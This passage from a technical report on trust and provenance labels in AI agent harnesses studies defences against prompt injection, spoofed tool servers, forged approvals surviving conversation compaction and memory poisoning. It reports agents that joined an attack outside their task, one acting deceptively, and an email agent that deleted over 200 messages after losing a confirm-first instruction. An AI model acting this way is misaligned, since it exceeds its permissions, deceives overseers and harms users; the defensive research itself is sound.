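The reviewers couldn't read all of this themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive. METR says it might not have noticed if the model had lied.

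The agents' motives remain partly a matter of interpretation. Fortune (2026), reporting on Hugging Face's technical report, describes the agents as searching for answers to the test. METR concludes from their recorded reasoning that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. METR had better evidence, though recorded reasoning is still the agents' own account. Replay could have tested the explanation, but OpenAI had deactivated the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, so the reviewers couldn't run it.

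It is also unclear how the agents understood messages from one another. METR says they may have taken other agents' requests as instructions. A source label on each message might have helped with that. But many agents knew the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, so a label probably would not have stopped them.

The records were of little use until somebody connected them. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the message board and to the same hacking test, but decided not to stop the run. On 5 July, OpenAI preserved the service's storage after an earlier compromise, but its incident response leaders didn't realise how important the board was. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face already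 had.

Context records also can't explain why a model was inclined to act this way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to also trace such behaviour to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months.

### Costs, privacy and retention

A record of every prompt can take little space if the harness saves each item once. Suppose a session grows steadily to 150,000 tokens over 200 model calls, at about four bytes per token. Saving the whole prompt for every call would take about 60 megabytes, while saving each item once would take about 0.6 megabytes, plus a short list of identifiers for each call.

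Reading the records can cost far more. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. Tracing Dana's payment would take a few minutes because the graph is small and the harness recorded the links as it ran.

A full log also collects private information, such as Dana's messages and her landlord's bank details. Zhu and Wang's system keeps only categories, reason codes, identifiers and hashes in its ordinary audit records, and stores the source text separately with its own access controls. Plain hashes don't protect short values, though. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possibilities, so anyone with the log could hash them all and look for a match. Including a secret key in the hash calculation prevents this. Zhu and Wang also warn that the short free-text summaries in their records could still leak information.

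Deleting the text early protects privacy but limits the investigation. Hashes can confirm that a surviving copy is genuine, but they can't restore a lost notice or support a replay. In Dana's case, the company would have needed to keep September's email for at least six weeks to find out why the assistant trusted the notice. One reasonable schedule would delete ordinary text after a few months, keep the provenance links for longer, and suspend all deletion once an investigation begins.

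Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An assistant that pays rent probably belongs to neither group, so Dana's employer would have to decide how long to keep the records.

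## What if a label is wrong?

Dana's company could trace its missing rent because the harness had recorded the notice as an email from an unverified sender. If the harness had labeled the notice as internal on arrival, the payment check would have approved the account ending 9082, and the log would have contained the wrong label.

### Causes of wrong labels

Sometimes nobody assigns a label and the default is unsafe. In the Agent Framework release that includes FIDES, a tool without a label counts as trusted and public. If a developer adds a web search tool and forgets to label it, text from any web page can enter the context as trusted. Microsoft lists this default among the release's limitations and asks developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead.

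A trusted channel can also deliver a stranger's text. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) describes a demonstration against Supabase, a database service, in which a prompt injection in a customer support ticket could make AI tools such as the code editor Cursor expose private tables. A harness that labelled items by connection would have classed the ticket as internal, because it came from the company's own database. The same paper mentions a May 2025 fault at Asana, a maker of project management software, that mixed data between as many as 1,000 organisations. A label naming the customer's own organisation as the source would have been wrong for that data.

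Some servers misrepresent themselves. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) lists tricks that worked in tests of agents connected to several servers. In one, a malicious server registers a tool under the same name as another server's tool and receives the calls meant for it. If the harness labels results by tool name, the malicious tool's output gets the genuine tool's label. In another, the server first presents a harmless tool, then changes the tool's requirements before the agent calls it.

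A label that was correct when assigned can also become wrong later. The Coalition for Secure AI cites a flaw in AI Engine, a WordPress plugin, that let users gain extra privileges through MCP on more than 100,000 websites until a patch in June 2025. If an intruder had used such a flaw to publish a false page on the city council's site, a harness that scored sources by domain would have given it the same weight as the council's own pages. A signature doesn't help if the intruder also has the signing key. A domain's label also becomes wrong when a business lets the domain lapse and a stranger registers it.

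Finally, software that assigns labels automatically can get them wrong. Fan and colleagues found that PACT's most important remaining error was giving tool output too much trust. A ticket database, for example, is easy to mislabel because it looks like a structured internal tool, even though customers write most of its contents.

### The debate over MCP's hints

The people who run a server usually have more information about its tools than the harness has, so it seems natural to ask them. MCP's revision of 26 March 2025 introduced tool annotations, which let servers describe their tools with a display title and four yes/no hints.

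| Hint | Question it answers | Assumed answer if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| destructiveHint | Can its changes destroy something, rather than only add to it? | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat a call with the same arguments? | No |
| openWorldHint | Does the tool deal with outside people or systems? | Yes |

These defaults are cautious, unlike Microsoft's. The open-world hint matters most for trust labels because it suggests that a tool's output may contain outside text. But "outside" could mean beyond the company's network or beyond the user's own computer. The operator of a ticket database could honestly mark it as not open-world because the database is inside the company.

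Clients must treat all annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During the original review, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers said the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered what they could do with it otherwise. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore everything an untrusted server puts in its annotations, even the title. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

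In March 2026, a post on the Model Context Protocol blog assessed the result. By then there were five open proposals for new annotations or related features, and the community had split. Companies wanted more annotations, while developers of autonomous agents saw confirmation prompts as an obstacle and preferred to isolate the agent in a sandbox. Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, had commented on an early draft of one proposal that he couldn't see what a client would do differently once it had the annotations.

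The case for hints is strongest when the parties cooperate. If Dana's company runs its own servers behind a login, it knows who wrote their annotations and can base rules on them. Hints can also reveal dangerous combinations of tools. An agent has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" if it can read private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. The danger of a tool that searches email depends on which other tools are in the session, and hints on all of them would let the client detect when a session combines all three abilities.

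A server can claim that its tool only reads files and then delete them. The Model Context Protocol post acknowledges this and suggests asking whether each new annotation is a hint or a contract. If an annotation is useful only when true, it needs enforcement elsewhere, such as through access rights or network controls. By this test, a trust label that determines whether Dana's rent is paid is a contract, so the payment check shouldn't accept one from an unknown server.

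A harness can still use hints from servers it doesn't trust if it acts on them only when they make the rules stricter. If an unknown server marks its output as containing outside text, the harness can class the output as external. At worst, a false mark causes an unnecessary refusal. The harness ignores any hint that the output contains no outside text. This partly answers Spahr-Summers's question, but a dishonest server will leave the warning out, so the harness also needs a cautious default.

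### SEP-1913 and its status

The proposal closest to this report's labels is SEP-1913, by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI. The existing hints describe a tool, but SEP-1913 would let a server label the data a particular call returns. This would help with a mail tool, which may return a colleague's memo on one call and a stranger's notice on the next. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a session's sensitivity could rise but never fall, a yes/no hint on any result would apply from then on, and the list of sources would grow as data moved between contexts. These rules closely resemble the cautious merge rule.

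SEP-1913 hasn't become part of the standard. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, lists it as a draft. The charter set up an interest group that can recommend changes but not make them, and one of the group's open questions is whether tool responses should have annotations at all. The next revision of the standard came out on 28 July, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no trust or sensitivity labels.

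Companies can already put labels in a general metadata field in MCP, and clients that don't recognise the labels ignore them. GitHub's MCP server returns labels this way if the user turns the feature on. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* announces plans to work with the MCP community on a proposal for labels and policies. WebMCP, a related design for tools on web pages, already has a simpler hint, which Puppeteer's *WebMCPAnnotation interface* describes as a warning that a tool's output may contain untrusted content, such as text from users or third parties.

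Even if MCP adopts SEP-1913, the server will still write the labels. A common format would save honest companies a lot of work, but dishonest ones could falsify the labels just as they can falsify today's hints.

### How accurate are automatic labels?

A company with hundreds of tools will want software to draft the labels. PACT guesses an argument's role from its name, type and description, so it labels "recipient" a target and "summary" content. To find a value's origin, it looks for an exact match in the user's words or an earlier tool result, then for a recognisable transformation of a known value. If neither works, it automatically gives the value low trust if the argument is sensitive, and otherwise uses a language model to find the origin.

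On 20 real MCP tools, Fan and colleagues found that this process assigned 87.1% of roles and 77.4% of origins correctly. If the two kinds of error are independent, both labels are right for about 67% of arguments, and all the labels in a three-argument call are right about 31% of the time.

Many of these errors don't weaken security. When PACT mislabels a message body as a target, it blocks a legitimate email. In the AgentDojo tests, wrong roles caused such false blocks, while wrong origins mainly affected text that passed from web pages into emails. PACT also blocks a call if the tool's contract leaves out an argument. But it has no such protection if a contract assigns a tool's output too high a trust level, because every later check relies on that level.

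### Why the average misleads

Suppose a harness uses labels to decide whether to pass or hold back each of 1,000 items, 20 of which are hostile. It makes the wrong decision for 5% of the hostile items and 5% of the others.

| Items | Passed | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hostile | 1 | 19 |
| 980 harmless | 931 | 49 |

The harness is right 95% of the time and misses one hostile item. The more obvious problem is that 49 of the 68 items it holds back are harmless, which anyone who reviews them will notice.

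However, the single miss depends on how the hostile items arrive. The expected number that pass is

hostile items passed = Σ (hostile items sent through channel c) × (miss rate of channel c)

Suppose one channel causes all the misses. Fifty of the 1,000 items are calendar invitations from outsiders, and the harness always classes them as internal because the company's own calendar delivers them. If the 20 hostile items are spread evenly, one is an invitation, and it passes. An attacker who discovers the weakness will send all 20 as invitations, and all 20 will pass. The harness's overall accuracy falls only from 95% to 93.1%, which a reader of the monthly report could easily mistake for noise.

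Attacks through outside content are realistic. The Model Context Protocol post mentions one that began with a malicious description in a Google Calendar event. Attackers can also find weak channels without much guessing, because some systems publish their defaults and labelling rules, and an attacker can test the rest one at a time. The most important measure is therefore the highest miss rate among channels that outsiders can write to.

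Fan and colleagues measured a similar effect by putting wrong roles into PACT's contracts. The table gives their results as percentages, measured with PACT's additional safety policies switched on.

| Wrong roles | Legitimate work allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 5% at random | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| 20% at random | 91.0 | 90.5 |
| 50% at random | 72.0 | 88.0 |
| Every target labelled as content | 100.0 | 40.0 |
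| Every content argument labelled as a target | 40.0 | 100.0 |

PACT still blocked 88% of attacks when half of all roles were wrong at random, but it blocked only 40% when all the errors fell on targets. A single wrong rule for account numbers could cause the same kind of failure.

### Labels from the receiving side

Labels are most dependable when the harness assigns them based on the connection through which an item arrived, much as *ROPE* does. If the harness has no rule for a connection, it should class the item as untrusted. This default increases label creep, but it means that a forgotten label causes a refusal, which somebody will probably report. Under a trusted default, nobody notices the missing label until an attack succeeds.

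Labeling by connection is crude, though, because everything from the mail server gets the same label. The operator of a service can often assign more accurate labels because it knows who is allowed to write where. GitHub publishes its server's labeling rules, and the reasons for them, on pkg.go.dev. The table shows some of the trust labels for a repository, which is a project's store of code.

| Result | Public repository | Private repository | Reason |
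|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Untrusted | Trusted | Outsiders can propose changes to public projects, but only collaborators can change private ones |
| Issues | Untrusted | Untrusted | An attacker may control the text |
| Logs of automated runs | Untrusted | Untrusted | They repeat text from code that an outsider may have influenced |
| Releases | Trusted | Trusted | Only collaborators can publish them |
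| Security alerts | Untrusted | Untrusted | They quote the suspect code |

These rules are based on who could have saved an item, which isn't always who wrote it. If a collaborator copies a stranger's library into a private repository, the stranger's comments become trusted text.

Microsoft, which worked with GitHub on these labels, says that issues from private repositories are trusted, but GitHub's documentation says that issues are always untrusted. The documentation is probably right, since it describes the code that assigns the labels. Treating private issues as untrusted is also safer, because employees often paste customers' bug reports into them. A developer who relied on Microsoft's description could write a policy for the wrong label.

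Microsoft has released a gateway that adds labels for servers that supply none. Someone has to write a labelling function for each tool and write or choose a policy for it. Microsoft also suggests a shortcut that uses the existing hints, labelling results from open-world tools as untrusted and results from tools that require a login as private. The shortcut works well when the hint is missing, because MCP then assumes the tool is open-world. It would fail for the ticket database whose operator honestly described it as closed.

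### One label or several

Many items have more than one author. For example, a GitHub issue's number comes from GitHub, but its text comes from a stranger. Microsoft's prototype can give each field its own label, and fields without one inherit the label of the structure that contains them. A message's text can therefore be labeled as readable by only two people while the rest of the tool call is labeled public.

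GitHub's server gives each result a single label, even when a search returns issues from many repositories. According to the documentation on pkg.go.dev, once the items are in the agent's context together, the agent can copy any of them anywhere. Labeling one item "public" could therefore lead a harness to release text that had mixed with private data.

GitHub is right about a harness that puts the whole result into the context. Separate labels are useful when the harness can keep fields apart, as FIDES does by hiding untrusted ones, or when it checks individual values, as PACT does. In other harnesses, separate labels add work and may create false confidence.

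Even labels for each field can be too coarse. Suppose a colleague in finance forwards the notice to Dana and writes "Is this real?" above it. The colleague's question and the fraudster's account number are now both in the body of one email from a verified employee. Mail programs mark forwarded text in different ways, so the harness can't reliably separate the two. It should give the whole body the trust level of its least trusted author. If it can't tell who that is, it should treat every forwarded email as external.

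### Admitting tool servers

A harness can refuse to connect to a server until somebody has vouched for it. Metere describes a system for this that works without changing MCP. A server publishes a short signed statement that gives its identity and its clearance, meaning the most sensitive level of data it may handle. Before calling any tool, the host (the application that contains the harness) does the following:

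1. It fetches the statement from a fixed address on the server.
2. It looks for the signing key in a list that the company approved in advance and that nobody can change while the host is running.
3. It checks that the key hasn't expired and may vouch for the stated clearance.
4. It verifies the signature.
5. It checks that the clearance is high enough for the planned use and that the statement covers the server's address.

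Even after a server is admitted, the agent may use only the tools the company has listed. Google's Gmail server publishes no clearance statement, so it is registered by hand in Metere's system, with a list of reading and drafting tools. If the agent follows planted text and calls "delete_everything", the host refuses the call before sending anything to Google.

Metere reports that the system rejected every forged statement and every disguised tool name in tests that used attacks written by a language model. Metere's company ships the system, so these are the developer's own tests. In the open version, a failed clearance check only produces a warning.

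Attestation defends well against an unknown server and against an impostor that wants to receive another server's calls, but it does little for the label on Dana's notice. The clearance limits what the host may send to the server, and it doesn't measure how far the host should believe what comes back. The company's mail server could pass every check and still deliver the fraudster's email unchanged. Metere also says that the system doesn't stop an admitted server from misusing the tools it may offer.

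### Expiry and audits

Approvals should expire, because servers and domains change hands. Metere's host checks the signing key's expiry date, but expiry and withdrawal of individual statements are still future work. MCP's July revision requires servers to specify how long a client may reuse a list of tools or a retrieved resource. This is only a caching hint set by the server, so a company can't use it to decide how long to trust the server's owner.

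The company has to decide for itself how often to recheck its sources. If it rechecks the owner of each approved domain every 90 days and a takeover is equally likely on any day, the label will be wrong for 45 days on average before the next check. Rechecking every 30 days reduces this to 15 days. It makes sense to recheck sources of payment details more often than sources of housing news.

Audits can find labels that were wrong from the start, but a purely random sample is a poor way to choose what to check. In the earlier example, a random sample of 100 of the 1,000 items has only a 10% chance of including the one hostile item that passed, and it would contain about five items from the weak channel, calendar invitations. Taking ten items from every channel would guarantee that the auditor checked ten invitations.

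The auditor also has to compare each label with the item's real author instead of looking for harm. All 50 invitations are mislabeled, so an auditor who checked who sent the first one would notice the error. An auditor who looked only for attacks would probably see nothing wrong, because 49 of the 50 are harmless when hostile items are spread evenly.

### A correct label on a wrong account number

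Suppose someone in finance phones the real landlord, hears the right account number, and types 4471 into the register instead of 4417. The finance team did produce the entry, the hash matches, the company approved the server, and "internal system" is the correct trust class under the company's policy. An auditor who compared the label with the author would find no error. The assistant looks up the account in the register, as it should, and sends Dana's rent to a stranger.

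If the landlord then emails the right number, the harness correctly labels it as external and blocks its use for a payment. The wrong number stays in use until somebody in finance checks it with the landlord again.

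## What if a label is lost on the way?

Windows has long labeled downloaded files with their source, and attackers have looked for ways to lose the label for just as long. When a browser or mail program saves a file from the internet, it also writes a short record called the Mark of the Web. On NTFS, the usual Windows file system, this record is stored in a separate stream named Zone.Identifier and contains a number for the file's origin, where 3 means the internet. The file's own bytes don't change, so a sender can't remove the mark by editing the document. Windows checks the mark before running a downloaded program, and Word opens marked documents in a restricted, read-only view.

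However, the mark belongs to one file, and unpacking an archive creates new files, so the unpacking program has to copy the mark to each of them. The popular program 7-Zip could fail to do this for files in an archive inside a marked archive, a flaw listed as CVE-2025-0411 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Trend Micro, the security company that reported the flaw, found that attackers had used it against organisations in Ukraine before 7-Zip's developer fixed it in November 2024. Copying a file to a USB stick also often removes the mark, because the file systems common on such sticks can't store the extra stream.

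Windows treats an unmarked file much like a local one, so a lost label has the same effect as a false "safe" label. The same risk arises whenever an agent's harness compacts a conversation, saves a memory or hands work to another component. Keeping the label is harder when compacting a conversation or saving a memory than when unpacking an archive, because a model writes new text.

### How a summary changes a policy

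Some defences base an agent's permissions on the user's request. In Progent, a language model turns the latest user message into a policy that lists the permitted tools and limits their arguments. Ordinary code then enforces the policy on every tool call. This works only if the latest user message actually comes from the user.

Fei and colleagues recorded 100 automatic compactions in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex. In all 1,108, the harness stored the summary as a user message, in the position that Progent reads. Neither product uses Progent, so the researchers generated its policies separately. Progent normally writes one policy per session, which a later summary can't affect, but they changed it to write a new policy for each request. The agent completed the second task in 41 of 60 two-task sessions with the changed version, compared with only 7 of 60 with a single policy.

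To find out whether the summary's words or its tag caused the problem, researchers ran banking tasks with a planted instruction and varied the content Progent received under the user tag after compaction.

| After compaction | Policy permitted something new | Policy named the attacker's account |
|---|---|---|
| Only a short follow-up from the user | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The user's original request, repeated | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
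| Summary under the user tag | 21 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| The same summary as a tool result | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

Another of their tests resembles Dana's case. The user states the landlord's account and asks what a notice says. The notice gives a different account as an ordinary fact. The harness compacts the conversation into a summary that lists both accounts side by side, and the user then asks the agent to pay this month's rent. When GPT-4o wrote the policy from the summary, it permitted a payment to the notice's account in 290 of 320 cases. The newer GPT-5.5 did so in 189 of 320. When the same two models wrote the policy from the user's own messages, neither permitted such a payment in any of 80 cases. An agent that read the summary paid the notice's account in 33 of 80 runs.

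The models that wrote the summaries added a warning to all 159 summaries that kept an account number from a planted instruction, and none of the resulting rent policies permitted the payment. When the notice gave the account number as plain data, they added a warning to only 30 of 319 summaries. This fits the text-only bound, since genuine notices also contain account numbers.

A summary's wording can matter as much as its content. With an older model writing the summaries, Gemini CLI's prompt tended to produce a note that Progent had blocked the attacker's transfer, and the next policy named the account in 3 of 20 cases. OpenHands' prompt produced a list of pending work that included the transfer, and the policy named the account in 9 of 11. Adding one warning sentence to finished summaries cut the policies that named the account from 92 to 58 of 150. That helps, but a company couldn't rely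 on it for payments.

Removing account numbers from summaries doesn't solve the problem either. Of 410 banking policies written from summaries without the attacker's account, 78 still permitted the transfer because they didn't restrict the recipient. When the researchers ran the agent under such policies, it went back to the planted text, found the account and completed the attacker's action in 26 of 80 runs.

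Compaction can also lose a restriction that the user set. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) cites a February 2026 report in *The San Francisco Standard* about an email agent. Its owner had told it to confirm before acting, but compaction dropped the instruction. The agent then deleted more than 200 messages that it had only been asked to review.

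### Roles lost before the summary

Some harnesses drop the roles before the summarising model reads the conversation. They join the whole conversation into one string and mark each speaker with ordinary characters, which a document can imitate. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) planted a forged user approval in material read by nine open-source coding agents and ran each agent's summary prompt 15 times.

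| How the harness passes the conversation on | Coding agents | Summaries that credited the approval to the user |
|---|---|---|
| One string with text labels | pi, opencode, Aider, OpenHands, Cline | 87–100% |
| Separate messages with a role field | Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | 0% |

The forged approval also worked as well as a real one in a small sandbox test. An agent that read pi's summary ran the attacker's command in 5 of 5 runs with a short conversation and 2 of 5 with a long one, the same as when the user had really given the approval. Without any approval, the agent never ran the command. Further compactions don't correct the error. In another test with pi, the summary credited the user in 67% of cases after the first compaction and still did after the fifth.

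The simplest repair is to change any characters in a document that imitate a speaker label. When Dabirsiaghi planted the same words without the label, pi's summaries credited them to the user 6% of the time, down from 87%. A harness can also compare the finished summary with the user's real messages. That check caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly downgraded 2% of legitimate claims.

Dabirsiaghi works for Pixee, a security company. Most of the tests ran only the summary step. The samples are small, but the gap between the two groups is too large for chance to be a plausible explanation.

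The 0% for Codex does not contradict the 1,108 compactions, because Dabirsiaghi measured whom a summary credits, while Fei and colleagues measured what a policy permits after a model reads the summary under the user tag. A summary can correctly attribute the account to a notice and still lead to a policy that permits paying it. Half of the 320 cases in the rent test used Codex's own summary prompt.

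### The authenticated-request gate

Fei and colleagues propose a four-step remedy in which the agent still reads the summary, but the policy comes only from the user's authenticated messages.

1. When a user message arrives, the harness gives it the next number in the session and computes a message authentication code over the session, the number, the origin and the exact text. The company can also choose trusted tools whose output gets a code.
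2. At compaction, ordinary code copies these items word for word and computes another code over the complete list in order. A model may summarise everything else.
3. Before the next policy, the gate checks every code. It also checks that the numbers run from 1 without gaps, that the last number matches the harness's own count, and that nobody has used this list before.
4. If everything matches, the model that writes the policy receives these items and nothing else from the conversation. If anything doesn't match, the harness installs an empty policy, and no tool can run.

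Suppose Dana asks the assistant to pay the rent, then writes, "Hold the payment until finance has checked." Each check stops a different attack on her instructions.

| Missing check | What could get through |
|---|---|
| Code on each message | A forged message in Dana's name |
| Code on the ordered list | A second copy of her request to pay, placed after her instruction to wait |
| Comparison with the harness's count | A list that ends before her instruction to wait |

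The researchers tested the gate on 40 attacked AgentDojo sessions. The table shows what happened after compaction.

| Source of the policy | What the agent read | Attacks completed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| Gate | Summary as a user message | 0 | 13 |
| Gate | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
| Gate | Only the user's messages | 1 | 26 |
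| User's request, no compaction | Full conversation | 2 | 27 |

The one attack that got past the gate also succeeded without compaction. Agents completed more tasks with only the user's messages than with a summary. These tasks may have been short enough for agents to look everything up again, which would be less practical after hours of work.

Storing the summary as a tool result, without a gate, also stopped every attack in this test, and the agent completed 18 tasks. But the policy then depends only on the latest message. In the rent test, a policy based only on the request to pay this month's rent never restricted the recipient, because the user had given the landlord's account in an earlier message.

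The researchers also attacked the gate directly by copying, reordering, deleting and withholding messages, among other methods. In 608 trials, the gate released either exactly the user's messages or nothing. An attacker who can damage the list can therefore stop the agent from working but can't change what the policy permits.

The gate treats text that Dana pastes into her message as her own words, and the text-only bound still applies if she lets a notice supply the account. A policy can also be too loose when the user's request is vague, which is why between two and six of the 40 gate policies in each test still permitted the attacker's call.

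Dana's original request was vague in this way because she never mentioned an account. Her company could fix this by trusting the account field of the payee register. The entry ending 4417 would then get its own code and survive compaction word for word, while the notice would not get a code. Nobody has yet tested the gate in a commercial harness, and the main tests used small, older models as agents.

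### OpenAI's change to Codex

Codex has a reviewer called Guardian that checks each action with side effects against what the user authorised. According to Fei and colleagues, OpenAI merged a change on 31 August 2026 that preserves Guardian's evidence across compaction. On 15 October it merged another that attributes the summary to the assistant instead of the user in the transcript that Guardian reads.

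The second change helped in their tests. They edited the summary in a saved session so that it falsely recorded a payment request from the user. The earlier version of Guardian approved the payment in 5 of 33 cases, and the later version approved none. But each version approved the payment in 2 of 33 cases when the user had really told the agent to follow a landlord's notice. Relabelling the summary can't help there, because the user did give that instruction.

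The relabelling corrects the tag on one kind of record but still accepts the user tag on all the others. The gate instead checks whether the harness received each message and whether the message is in its original place in the sequence.

Fei and colleagues based the metadata filter described earlier on OpenAI's rule. The filter matched the gate until messages passed through a file the agent could edit, and it failed to detect a missing user message. These results are for the researchers' filter and may not apply to Codex itself. If a harness keeps user messages where the agent can't change them, relabelling takes less work and is probably good enough.

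### Binding a memory to its origin

A memory note can outlast its source by months, like the note Dana's assistant saved about the landlord's bank details. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that the harness has to permanently record a note's origin when the agent writes the note, because an attacker can influence anything a later check might examine.

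Louck, who also co-wrote the work on standing, describes three ways an untrusted origin can be hidden. The agent can reword outside text in its own notes, which removes any suspicious phrasing and may break the recorded link to the source. A trusted tool can return text that an attacker wrote. An attacker can also plant the same claim in several places so that it looks confirmed.

A check that scores the wording fails in all three cases. A check that follows links between notes can fail in the first two.

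When the harness stores an item, Louck's system limits how that item can be used. Items from the user or a trusted tool can support an action, the agent's own notes can only inform one, and outside content can't support one. A note based on several items gets the lowest trust level among them, as under the merge rule. Similarly, a tool's output counts as trusted only if the tool is on an approved list and everything passed to it was trusted.

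An outside value can still become usable if two independent trusted sources confirm it or if the user approves one specific action. That approval specifies the tool, the value and the amount, and works only once. If the landlord really changed banks, the company's register and the landlord's bank could together confirm the new account. Two services run by the same company would count as one source.

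To support the argument, Louck used a program that checks every possible state of a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions. When the model's security check relied on wording or links, the program found that the system could break the security rule by storing untrusted text, rewording it and acting on it. When each item's origin was fixed as it was written to memory, none of the 3,270 reachable states broke the rule. Louck extends the result to larger systems with an argument made partly by hand. The proof also assumes that every item had the right label when it arrived, which can be false, as described in the previous section.

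The table gives the share of attacks, as a percentage, that led to a harmful action, averaged over eight models.

| Defence | Direct attack | Attack with a hidden origin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 |
| Scores the wording | 0 | 68 |
| Follows links to sources | 0 | 47 |
| Tracks labels within one session | 84 | 68 |
| Fixes the origin at writing | 0 | 0 |

Louck's system also let through every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. It worked with Mem0, a memory product that rewrites what it stores. With Mem0, attacks fell from 50% of 96 sessions to none, because the origins were in a separate record that Mem0 couldn't rewrite.

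The comparison with other defences is less convincing, because Louck wrote simplified versions of them. The version based on FIDES and CaMeL treats all stored memory as clean, so it was bound to fail. A real company could save FIDES's labels with each memory. The results support recording where each memory came from and keeping that record across sessions, but they don't show how the full systems would perform.

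*MemLineage*, the closest alternative, uses weighted links between memories. It blocks a sensitive action if the supporting text includes a memory with a strong enough link to outside content. Louck objects that an attacker can weaken such a link, and that the system then treats the memory as trusted.

In a test of this objection, Louck's version of *MemLineage* let through 78% of attacks that used reworded notes. A stricter version, which refused any action with an unclear link, stopped all of these attacks. But it also refused every legitimate action with an unclear link, and it still let through 74% of attacks in which a trusted tool repeated planted text.

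Louck's own rule treats every note based on outside content as untrusted, so it doesn't require judging the strength of links. This led to more interruptions, because the user had to approve any action that depended on an outside value that trusted sources hadn't confirmed, even if the value was correct. The rule also covers only actions, so an answer based on an untrusted note can still mislead Dana.

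*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a similar principle, that a summary may preserve information but must not raise the authority of its source. Its system, PPMF, stores each memory with its source, trust level and history of changes. Before a risky tool call, it checks the provenance of each argument. A trusted note about the landlord's name therefore can't make an account number from an email count as trusted.

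The survey by Wang and colleagues recommends recording even more for each memory, including the supporting evidence and a confidence level. It also suggests separating facts the agent observed from facts it inferred. In Dana's case, that separation would show whether the landlord had told the company about the email practice or the assistant had guessed it.

### How much authority memory loses

In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often ordinary memory software loses the limits on a claim's use. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations. In each pair, the same claim comes once from the user and once from a source that can't authorise its later use, such as a third party's report.

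The study tested seven ways of writing memories with each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some memories gave the weaker source's claim too much authority. The remaining combination avoided the error only because it saved none of those claims. On average, the models saved 17.8% of the weaker sources' claims with too much authority, saved 8.2% with their limits intact, and didn't save the other 74%.

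Much of the apparent safety therefore came from the models failing to save the claim. When the researchers made the models save it, the share that gained authority rose from 21.6% to 55.8%. Instructing the models to preserve who had made the claim and whether the user agreed reduced the share to 9.9%.

They then gave agents a ready-made memory and a task that the memory's source didn't authorise. The table shows how often the agents took the forbidden action, as a percentage averaged over seven models.

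| Memory text | No separate label | Correct separate label |
|---|---|---|
| Source missing | 50.3 | 5.8 |
| Source named in the sentence | 40.5 | 2.7 |

When both the source and the label were missing, agents took the action about equally often whether or not it was authorised. Naming the source in the sentence helped much less than a separate label. Even with a label, GPT-5.4 mini took the forbidden action in 33.1% of cases when the sentence left out the source.

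The labels in this table were correct by design, but software can also assign them. In a complete test, a model found the message each memory came from, and code turned that message's role into a label. Forbidden actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, while completed tasks rose from 139 to 140. The agent still failed most of the legitimate tasks, partly because it had never saved the information it needed.

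### False permissions without an attacker

Source labels can't prevent every memory error. Cerruti and colleagues studied agents that keep notes on who may do what, with no attacker present. In one example, an approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a supplier, then limits the permission to lunches. Later, a purchasing record, which has no power to change permissions, lists the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The agent adds refreshments to its notes and later orders them.

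They tested seven models as note-takers and two as agents, in procurement, cybersecurity and finance. The table gives percentages averaged over the three areas.

| How the agent keeps its notes | Unauthorised requests carried out | Legitimate requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, written once from the full history | 1.3 | 97.4 |
| Free text, updated after each new batch of messages | 14.9 | 90.2 |
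| Structured records, written once from the full history | 0.8 | 95.9 |
| Structured records, updated after each new batch | 27.7 | 94.5 |
| The same, but rebuilt from the full history after every third batch | 4.3 | 96.0 |

Structured records with source identifiers did worst when the model updated them step by step. A structured format makes a false permission easier to inspect, but the agent still relies on it. Once the notes contained a false permission, the agents acted on it in 99% of trials.

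Telling the note-taker to record only permissions from authorised approvers helped in procurement and finance, but in cybersecurity it raised the share of unauthorised requests carried out from 10.5% to 20.4%.

Rebuilding the notes helped more, but the note-taker might have to read up to three times as much text, and the benefit didn't last. In one small procurement test, agents carried out 2.5% of unauthorised requests when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages, but 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

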